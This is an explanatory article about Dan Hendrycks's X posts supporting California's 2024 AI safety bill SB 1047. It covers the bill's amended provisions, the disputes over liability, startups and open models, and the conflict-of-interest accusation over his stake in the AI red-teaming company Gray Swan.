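# Dan Hendrycks's X threads defending California's SB 1047

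## The bill and Hendrycks's posts about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the risk that very expensive AI models might cause or enable a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the argument before the veto took place on X (formerly Twitter), where Dan Hendrycks was one of the bill's better-known defenders.

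Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher and the executive and research director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 he also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar. He had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company, and its launch that July led opponents to accuse him of a conflict of interest.

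Hendrycks was connected to the bill through the CAIS Action Fund, the centre's separate lobbying arm and one of the bill's three co-sponsors. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and often helps write it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. The other two co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI policy, and the Californian arm of the Economic Security Project, an economic policy group. In a podcast interview, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the fund was created partly because American tax law restricts lobbying by charities. Brandon Gorrell quoted the interview in the online magazine Pirate Wires (July 2024).

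Two of Silicon Valley's most prominent investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, each joined with hundreds of startups to send an open letter against the bill. Both profit when small companies grow, so they had a direct interest in any rule that might make it more expensive to build a model or adapt someone else's. a16z calls its political programme the "little tech agenda".

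### What the final text would have required

The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed its main duties on the developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to models that cost less by lowering the computing thresholds.

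The bill was concerned with "critical harm", and it defined that term by scale:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
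- other grave harms of comparable severity.

A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against its theft and misuse. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training run and any copies under the developer's control, and had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from derivatives (copies and modified versions of the model), and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state attorney general, who could ask for the full version.

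Before releasing a model, the bill would have required developers to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 1 January 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit of their compliance and would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

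The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. Employees were also protected if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, covered or not, even if the company had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

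The attorney general would enforce the bill through civil suits, seeking fines, damages or court orders. Fines on developers could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million line. They applied only if the violation had done actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

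Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and supported the bill, expected much of its effect to come from publicity. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), he described outsiders reading the plans, repeating the tests and publicly pressuring a company that fell short, with court orders reserved for dire cases.

Beyond these core provisions, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations, and a consortium would have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

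### A text that kept changing

That text did not exist for most of 2024, so people were arguing about earlier versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a page on a legislation-tracking service, lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, after earlier changes in May. The bill went to the governor on 9 September.

Some of the amendments changed the bill's basic terms. In the spring the bill centered on "hazardous capability", which an analysis for the California Senate explains as the capability to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The final text uses the term critical harm instead and defines it without that comparison. In June a committee of the California Assembly proposed deleting the "limited duty exemption", under which a developer could certify that its model had no hazardous capability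 and avoid most of the bill's duties. The same committee proposed outside audits from 2028, a date later changed to 2026. In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", removed the penalty of perjury, and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

Because SB 1047 was amended, a complaint about it or a defence of it could be accurate in May and wrong by September, so any statement by Hendrycks or his critics has to be read against the version current at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, accused opponents of misdescribing four things: how confident developers had to be in a model's safety, what perjury meant, how far the shutdown duty reached, and which developers the bill covered. Amendments had affected at least the first three.

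### The posts in order

| Date in 2024 | Post | Text of the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February, shortly after the 7th | Thread explaining and defending the provisions | As introduced |
| Mid-June | "PR playbook" for opposing AI legislation | 5 June version, with the Assembly committee's changes arriving |
| 17 July | Replies about audits and Gray Swan | 3 July version |
| Later in July | Announcement that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan | 3 July version |
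| August, by the 22nd | Post on Nvidia's chip sales, which does not mention the bill | August amendments |

Gorrell describes the February thread without quoting it. The later posts are known through quotations in Gorrell (17 July) and Mowshowitz (June and August). These quotations omit most of the exchanges Hendrycks was taking part in.

Hendrycks wrote the February thread in response to the bill's introduction. According to Gorrell, it went through the provisions in detail and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their state legislators. Hendrycks was therefore campaigning for the bill as well as explaining it, though his position at CAIS was publicly known. The thread cannot show what he thought of the audit requirement, which was added to the bill four months later.

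Hendrycks had few critics to answer at first. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz recalls that the bill drew little notice, despite coverage in the San Francisco Chronicle and the Washington Post, until a burst of objections on Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack that spring. Part of the alarm came from an apparently mistaken claim that legislators had fast-tracked the bill. The record of Hendrycks's arguments from this phase comes mainly from people who disliked them. One opponent wrote on X of listening to him for several hours and reading his infographic of talking points, which presented the bill as protecting open models (models whose weights anyone can download) and fine-tuned versions of them. The opponent found him charming but accused him of deliberate fabrication. The post is decent evidence of what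 the infographic claimed, but very poor evidence of his motives.

The June post, the first whose wording is available at length, appeared around the time of the Assembly committee's amendments, when critics were objecting both to the bill's numerical thresholds and to regulators' power to change them. Mowshowitz's *AI #69* (2024) quotes Hendrycks's "PR playbook for opposing any possible AI legislation". In it, opponents call a flexible standard too vague to comply with. If a law sets a clear number such as 10^26, they ask "Why not 10^27?" and predict that it will soon be out of date. If the law lets regulators update the number, they call it authoritarian and warn of regulatory capture, in which an interest group gets regulators to serve its interests. Hendrycks closed by saying that policy design involves trade-offs between specificity and flexibility.

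All three examples came from SB 1047. The flexible standard was the "significantly more difficult" test from the spring text, the number was the bill's threshold for computing power, and the power to update it was among the committee's June proposals. The post was a reasonably fair description of the debate, since Mowshowitz reports hearing at the same time that one threshold might end up too high, that it might end up too low, and that it was inflexible. But different people can make different objections without anyone being inconsistent, and a bill can be vague in one clause and rigid in another. Mowshowitz, who was on Hendrycks's side, granted that each of these problems is sometimes real. The post is about the opponents' habits and doesn't settle whether SB 1047 had struck the right balance.

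On 2 July Hendrycks testified for the bill before the legislature's judiciary committee. On 16 July Gray Swan, a company he co-founded, announced its launch, and critics suggested that a law requiring outside audits would bring him business. The next day, in a post that Gorrell quotes, he replied that the bill's audits resembled those of the accounting firm PwC. He wrote that auditors would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing had been good enough. In another reply he said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the kind of audits the bill required and that he was not involved in any such work. Later in July he announced that he would give up his equity in the company.

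His account of the audits matched how other supporters understood them. Mowshowitz had written in June that an auditor would only need to verify that a company had complied with its own plan. The enrolled text goes somewhat further and requires an audit of compliance with the whole section on developers' duties. One of those duties is to have a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to detect an unreasonable risk. An auditor following that wording would have found it somewhat hard to avoid judging whether the tests were any good.

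Mowshowitz's *AI #78* (2024) collected reactions to the amended bill in August. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes had resolved his two main concerns. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who had earlier thought the bill went too far, now called it very reasonable. The same issue quotes a post in which Hendrycks wrote, "NVIDIA gave us an AI pause," arguing that the chipmaker had rationed supplies to OpenAI to build up OpenAI's competitors, and that as a result no model trained with more than 10^26 operations had yet appeared. He did not mention SB 1047, but the bill used the same figure as a threshold for coverage. If he was right, no model on the market was large enough to be covered when the legislature passed the bill that month.

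## Disputed claims about liability, startups and open models

a16z published its main case against SB 1047 on 19 June 2024, and Y Combinator's letter appeared two days later. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July, and a16z replied to him on 2 August. Hendrycks had taken up some of the same points in his infographic in May. Otherwise the surviving answers from his side are mostly Wiener's and those of sympathetic writers.

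### Liability and perjury

Roughly 140 AI startups signed Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The signatories argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create ...". They also warned that, because of a penalty for perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, wanted no liability for model developers. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) compared the bill to holding carmakers responsible for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

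The perjury claim came from a clause in the June text that required a senior officer of the developer to sign a yearly certification under penalty of perjury. The certification had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked compliance.

Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. An officer who honestly but mistakenly judged a model safe would not have committed perjury, while one who knowingly lied about a failed test might have. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings listed Y Combinator's perjury claim among misrepresentations of the bill and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury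 because intent is hard to prove.

The spring version of SB 1047 included a safe harbour for honest mistakes, which the California Assembly committee's analysis reproduces. A developer who wrongly certified that a model had no hazardous capability could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it met the other rules. The committee removed the safe harbour along with the exemption it was part of.

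In its August reply, a16z (2024) granted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and it included knowledge of the facts in its own account of the legal standard. That more or less gives up the claim about jail for failing to foresee misuse. The firm still objected that officers would have to swear to judgment calls about the size and likelihood of possible harms, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certifications less informative. This is a sensible complaint about sworn risk assessments, but a much smaller one than Y Combinator's.

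Y Combinator's concern about misuse by other people was more justified. The June text covered harm that a model "enabled" as well as harm it caused, so a developer could have been liable for someone else's attack. But this applied only if the harm was critical and the developer had broken one of the bill's duties, so Midha's phrase "any misuse" was far too broad.

Wiener replied that injured people could already sue developers under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, and that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller". a16z countered that contracts govern most software use and usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. Those contracts protect a developer from claims by its customers, but much less from claims by a stranger injured in an attack on a power grid. a16z was still right that the bill created new liability, because it added duties to those under existing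 law. The bill's final text also voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto a model's users.

Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the harms the bill listed. The June text required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. An earlier draft had required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is closer to Midha's description, but legislators had replaced that phrase before he spoke. By August, a16z was instead quoting the definition and correctly objecting that it specified only what reasonable assurance did not mean.

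In August, the bill's standard changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings thought reasonable care was probably less demanding but much better established, with hundreds of years of precedent. The change would not have satisfied Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng imagined a developer who takes safeguards in good faith and then, years later, faces an aggressive prosecutor and a jury with different ideas of what was reasonable. Every business faces some version of this risk under negligence law, but it is probably worse in a field with few settled practices for a jury to compare against.

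Removing the perjury clause left the amended bill with no criminal penalties. Lying in the statement of compliance carried only the civil liability that California already imposes for submitting false documents to the government.

Wiener was wrong to write in his July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that time also let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. In August, legislators limited this power at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and thought it made the bill much less protective.

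Brookings then overstated the change by saying that the attorney general could no longer sue until critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the final text, that kind of condition applies to fines on developers but not to court orders, which are in a separate clause. Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, therefore expected that the attorney general could still seek an order against a careless developer before anyone was hurt, though he thought the bar would be high.

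### Startups and the thresholds

Wiener wrote in his letter that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", because of the $100 million threshold. The CAIS Action Fund told the Assembly that the bill would take steps towards "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied that it would apply to startups because its threshold was "arbitrary and shifting".

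Part of Ramaswamy's case was that several companies in a16z's portfolio had each raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill counted only spending on computing power for a particular model, not fundraising, salaries or data. That answered some of Midha's questions about what the $100 million included, though not whether earlier or failed training runs counted. Still, the bill had no exemption for young companies, so a startup that spent $100 million on computing power for one sufficiently large model would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener's "not startups" was therefore accurate for all but a few very well-funded startups.

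a16z also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". In the July text the fine-tuning threshold was indeed 3 × 10^25 operations with no dollar figure attached. That is still an enormous amount of fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million.

The firm then counted three existing models above the 3 × 10^25 threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. It was wrong to apply that threshold, which was for companies that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. These three developers had trained new models, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener had pointed out a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached that figure.

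A16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill did include derivatives with no minimum size, but its duties fell on "developers", meaning whoever had trained the covered model or fine-tuned it past the threshold. Brookings concluded that a16z had misconstrued that definition.

a16z had a better argument about shifting thresholds. It complained that a state agency could redefine covered models from 2027 with no guardrails. The Assembly committee considered the agency's discretion "considerably constrained", since any change had to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards, and the agency could not change the $100 million figure. But until August the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum dollar figure, so the agency could in principle have lowered it far enough to include small companies. The $10 million minimum added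 that month prevented this.

Opponents disagreed about what falling computing prices would do. Midha expected the bill to cover more and more small developers. In a coalition letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that a company whose model met the thresholds would stay regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model more cheaply six months later and avoid regulation. The coalition read the text correctly, because the bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds. Cheaper computing would therefore have taken new models out of the bill's scope, and more startups would have come under it only if their budgets grew.

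An example shows how the final rules divided responsibility. Suppose a large company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes its weights. One startup spends $2 million fine-tuning the model, and another spends $12 million fine-tuning it and uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

| | $2 million fine-tune | $12 million fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Is the startup a developer under the bill? | No | Yes, of a new covered model |
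| What must the startup do? | Nothing | Publish a safety protocol, test before release, be able to shut down its own copies, report incidents and hire an auditor |
| Who answers for the fine-tuned model? | The original company, as supporters read the bill | The startup |

The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the first startup has no obligations, and Mowshowitz treats its model as the original developer's. However, the bill defines a fine-tuned derivative as one that cost *more* than $10 million but used too few operations to be a new covered model. Read literally, this means the $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and the original company would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications.

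The second startup's duties depend on whether it passes both thresholds. At the price used above, $12 million would buy only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so responsibility would stay with the original company. Computing would have had to become much cheaper for the startup to count as a developer. Mowshowitz expected the required 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027.

Y Combinator also said that companies outside California would escape the bill, which would give startups a reason to leave. Wiener answered in a letter that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California". a16z pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer doesn't mention California either. The firm concluded that the bill might unconstitutionally burden trade between states, or that courts might presume it stopped at the state border, in which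 case developers could avoid it by moving. A court might, however, have read the condition Wiener described into the bill.

Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build on models that larger companies publish, and Mowshowitz conceded that they would lose out if the bill led such a company to withhold one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted this: "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (quoted in The Nation, 2024).

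### Open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and others can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Brookings reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Developers of open models therefore worried about any duty to shut a model down or to prevent dangerous modifications.

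On 26 May, Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer who opposed the bill, attacked Hendrycks's infographic on X. He quoted its promise that a new council would "advocate for safe and secure open source AI development" and objected that an advisory board could not protect anything. He was right, because under the June text the committee could write guidelines for evaluating open models, suggest incentives such as tax credits, and advise on policy, but it could not exempt anyone from the bill. In July, Wiener used almost the same line as the infographic, and a16z replied that the tax credits would need a separate law.

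Jeffries also called the bill a "de-facto ban" on advanced open models, because developers had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Whether he was right depends on the version:

- The passage Jeffries quoted covered copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could mean almost anybody.
- The text in print in early June named the original developer and operators of computing clusters instead. It excluded models released under a standard licence that anyone could accept, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was needlessly hard to interpret.
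- The 20 June version was simpler and created a new problem. It limited the shutdown of derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit.
- The August amendments applied the limit to both.

The bill was still unclear on this point when Wiener wrote on 1 July that it had become "crystal clear". a16z argued that the unqualified phrase applied to every covered model, wherever the copies were. The Assembly committee plainly intended otherwise, since it wrote in its analysis that the open source community could "rest easy", but even Brookings found the wording ambiguous.

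*Lies and deception*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-writer, nevertheless treated the shutdown claim as one of a16z's two main falsehoods. That is too harsh on the firm's July reading, but a fair criticism of anyone who repeated the claim after August. The article also cited Hendrycks's contribution to the bill to answer a16z's charge that no AI experts had seriously collaborated on it.

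On fine-tuning, Hendrycks seems to have been talking about people who modify a model, and Jeffries about the company that releases it. The infographic claimed that the bill protected fine-tuned versions. Jeffries responded by quoting a clause that counted a capability as hazardous even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Both were partly right. As Mowshowitz explained in Asterisk, the requirements fell on the original developer and not on those who modified its model. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in the Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that third parties could do "whatever they want" with a released model, which was true unless they did enough fine-tuning to become developers themselves. However, the company that published the weights had to consider what others might turn its model into.

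Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for its model through almost 3 × 10^25 operations of someone else's fine-tuning, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The Assembly committee also doubted that a developer could meet this obligation. "It is not clear that this is possible," its analysis concluded. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text), compared with some 13 trillion in the original training of GPT-4, according to leaked figures. Its solution was to let the agency revise the threshold later, which left the technical problem unsolved.

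In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), written in mid-June, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, argued that the bill's effect would be "very different" from what Wiener intended. He set aside whether Wiener's goals were good. The shutdown clause supported his argument, at least until August.

The final text kept liability for derivative models but narrowed it. The original developer could be liable for harm from a malicious fine-tune only if its own creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled the harm and it had failed to take reasonable care. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. If a model posed an unreasonable risk that no safeguard could reduce once its weights were public, the developer could not publish them. Mowshowitz accepted this,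 and argued that if the bill held back open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous.

SB 1047 could have prevented the release of some open models, though it did not ban them. Its duty of care was harder to meet for a company that publishes its model's weights than for one that keeps them private and can monitor its users. The shutdown rule was easier on companies that publish weights, because it did not require developers to recall copies they no longer controlled.

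Ng rejected the whole approach, arguing in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that safety depends on the application, not the model, just as nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He added that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that strips an open model of its safety training. This makes the developer's duty harder to meet, but it also weakens the case for regulating only applications. Product rules work on companies that sell blenders, but they would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to attack a power grid.

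## The conflict-of-interest accusation

The day before Gray Swan launched, the complaint about Hendrycks's organisation, CAIS, was mostly about ideology. Fortune (2024) noted on 15 July that CAIS took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on the risk of AI destroying humanity. Pirate Wires put the grants at around $10 million. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, had dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with similar ties as "EA just doing EA things." Unlike a grant to a charity, shares in an AI safety company might make Hendrycks richer if SB 1047 passed.

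### From the launch to the divestment

Gray Swan worked in secret until 16 July, when it announced itself. Its first two products were Shade and Cygnet. Shade automates red-teaming, which means attacking an AI model to find ways of making it misbehave. When people on X suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, he replied on 17 July that the bill's audits were PwC-style and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. He described himself as an adviser to the company, whose website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

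Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, set out the accusation at length two days later. The copy at Pirate Wires (2024) has the correct date, 19 July. Another copy carries the date 19 June, which must be a mistake because the text mentions the July launch. Gorrell's argument ran as follows:

1. Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name".
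2. The bill would make developers of the largest models follow safety protocols and submit to outside audits.
3. Gray Swan's tools could supply the test data that developers and their auditors would need.
4. Hendrycks, as a co-founder, could therefore profit from a market he had helped to create. He could also gain power over the industry if his company's methods became the standard for judging a model safe.

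On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his "entire financial stake" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047.

Gorrell's headline presents the conflict as a fact, but in the text he writes only that there "could be" one. His weakest claim is that Hendrycks might end up controlling how safety standards were enforced, because the attorney general would have handled enforcement. Under the final text, a state agency would have written the rules for auditors, and nobody with a financial interest in a company regulated by the Board of Frontier Models could have served on it. Gray Swan might still have had some informal influence, since the bill required developers to consider industry best practices.

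Gorrell also pointed to a contract worth about £129,000 for Gray Swan to work on safeguards and measure offensive cyber capabilities for the British government. He suggested that the company could use this position to promote a law like SB 1047 in Britain, but the contract is better evidence that a government would pay for such work without such a law.

### Audits and tests

To illustrate Hendrycks's distinction between two kinds of audit, suppose a developer promises in its safety protocol to make 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of a new model, and to hold the model back if any attempt succeeds. A PwC-type auditor would check the records to see whether the developer made the attempts and acted on the results. An auditor who judged the quality of the testing would also ask whether 1,000 attempts were enough, and whether a more skilled attacker would have succeeded.

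An accounting firm could do the first job with some technical help. The second requires people who are good at attacking models, which is Gray Swan's speciality. If Hendrycks was right about the bill, it gave his company no particular advantage in selling audits. The final text blurred the distinction, since an auditor who found a violation would have had to include in its report any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. That is closer to judging the work than Hendrycks's description suggests, although he was writing about the July version.

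Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He mainly objected that Gray Swan could make money without being the auditor, because a tool like Shade could produce the developer's test results that PwC would then check.

This is a good objection, and Hendrycks does not answer it in the quoted replies. If auditors only check whether a developer ran its tests, the choice of tests matters even more. The final bill required tests before release. It also required the yearly compliance statement to give contact details for "any third parties relied upon to validate compliance", so the drafters evidently expected some developers to use outside help.

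Gorrell went too far, though, in writing that the data "would first need to be collected by a tool like Shade". A developer could have written its own tests, and the bill did not require anyone to buy testing software. There would also have been few customers at first, because no released model was yet large enough for the bill to cover.

Gorrell also noticed that Hendrycks had denied only an "intention" or "plan" to offer audits. Gray Swan ruled them out in its statement: "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". The company added that its products were for developers of every size and that its business model did not depend on the bill. But its specific denial concerned the auditing requirements, and it did not say whether developers might use Shade to meet the testing requirements. The company probably gave up little by promising not to audit, since a firm that had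 supplied a developer's tests would have had trouble passing as that developer's independent auditor.

Gray Swan's later history partly supports both sides. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers. Eleven recent system cards (developers' reports on a model and its testing) cited its evaluations, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some of the largest developers did use Gray Swan to test models before release, much as Gorrell had expected, but they did so even though SB 1047 never became law. Link also gives tightening regulation around the world as one reason unsecured AI is becoming more costly to deploy. Regulation evidently helps Gray Swan's sales, even if the company never depended on this bill.

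### Who drafted the bill

The origin of the audit requirement does not fit the accusation well. Under the 5 June version of the bill, the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have created only an "optional" accreditation process for auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the committee proposed the amendments that made audits mandatory. Developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The co-sponsors may have encouraged the change, but Gorrell offered no evidence that they had.

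His broader claim about authorship rests largely on the interview with the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Calvin said Wiener had published an "intent bill", a statement that he planned to legislate on the subject, and had then asked the Action Fund and the other co-sponsors to help work it out. Calvin said the co-sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

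Calvin had a reason to play down his employer's role, but he gave this account in May, before Gray Swan's launch prompted the accusation. His account is also compatible with the co-sponsors having drafted much of the wording, since a senator can have the final say over text that others wrote. Gorrell quoted Calvin's answer and then set it aside as possibly "an issue of semantics". The interview supports a claim that the Action Fund helped to write the bill, but it does not support "in all but name".

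Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. In one editor's note, it withdrew a statement that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors. The Assembly committee had proposed in June that the division accredit them, so Gorrell may have been working from an older version of the bill. In another note, added after Calvin contacted the magazine, it revised the order of events to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. The same note contradicts this order by reporting Calvin as saying that the request to co-sponsor came before the fund existed, though Wiener made the first approach in both versions.

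All of this concerns the Action Fund, and there is much less evidence about what Hendrycks did himself. Goldman (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had made headlines by "playing a big role in drafting" SB 1047, but gave no details or source. Lovely and his co-writer, who supported the bill, credited him only with "input".

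In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, one reader called Hendrycks "heavily involved and very much an insider". Another replied that this was "flat out wrong". The second reader said Hendrycks had no part in drafting the intent bill of September 2023 and was not heavily involved in the co-sponsors' work. The reader added that people who followed the bill on Twitter had overestimated his role because his account was among the most popular ones posting updates. This explanation is plausible, but the commenter was unnamed and offered no evidence. Hendrycks probably did influence the bill, given his position at CAIS and his testimony for it, though nobody in this dispute identified a clause that he wrote.

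### What the divestment settled

Hendrycks announced the divestment on X. Goldman's summary of the post does not mention a challenge to venture capitalists to give up their own holdings, so it is not evidence that he made one.

How much Hendrycks gave up is also uncertain. After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible" because he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. Readers questioned the figure, and Alexander corrected it in a footnote, writing that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million figure came from Hendrycks, who said he had turned down that much equity in xAI.

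Gray Swan's fundraising in 2026 suggests that Hendrycks's stake might have become valuable, but neither he nor Gray Swan disclosed how much of the company he owned in their statements about the divestment. The word "divest" could also mean either that he sold the shares or that he gave them away.

Hendrycks refused equity elsewhere, which makes it harder to believe that he supported SB 1047 for the money. According to TIME, he said he held no equity in xAI and accepted only a token salary there to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024, when he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, he told Goldman that he had no equity there either and that the job paid $12 a year.

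Still, Hendrycks had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense until late July, whether or not he acted on it. He part-owned Gray Swan, a company that tested AI models, while he campaigned for a law that would require such tests. He testified for the bill two weeks before Gray Swan launched, when the public did not yet know about the company. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that he had been "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and had divested only then. "Caught" implies that he had been hiding the stake, which the reader did not show, but the point about timing is fair.

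Because Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan, he would not profit as an owner if the bill became law. Giving them up could not undo any influence the stake may have had on his earlier work. He also kept his connection to the company, and he might reasonably have wanted it to succeed even without being paid.

### The opponents' interests

The venture capitalists who opposed the bill had a much larger financial conflict of interest. Lovely described a16z as a $43 billion firm, and part of that money was in AI startups whose costs the bill might have raised. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had campaigned hard against SB 1047, told Fortune (2024) that December, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and they were among the companies most likely to have to comply with it.

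These interests were at least obvious, since venture capital firms own shares in startups. Asking such a firm to divest from its own business would also be unrealistic. Hendrycks spoke as the head of a nonprofit, so readers had less reason to suspect he owned part of a company in the field. His organisation had also helped write the bill, which gave people more reason to ask about his finances than about an ordinary supporter's.

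The closest parallel to Hendrycks among the bill's opponents is Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. She argued in a Fortune opinion piece that the bill's shutdown provision would devastate open-source AI. As Lovely pointed out, she did not disclose that a16z had invested in her $1 billion AI company. Like Hendrycks, Li had a reputation as an academic expert and a financial connection that many readers would not have known about. The argument that Hendrycks should have disclosed his stake before July therefore also applies to her.

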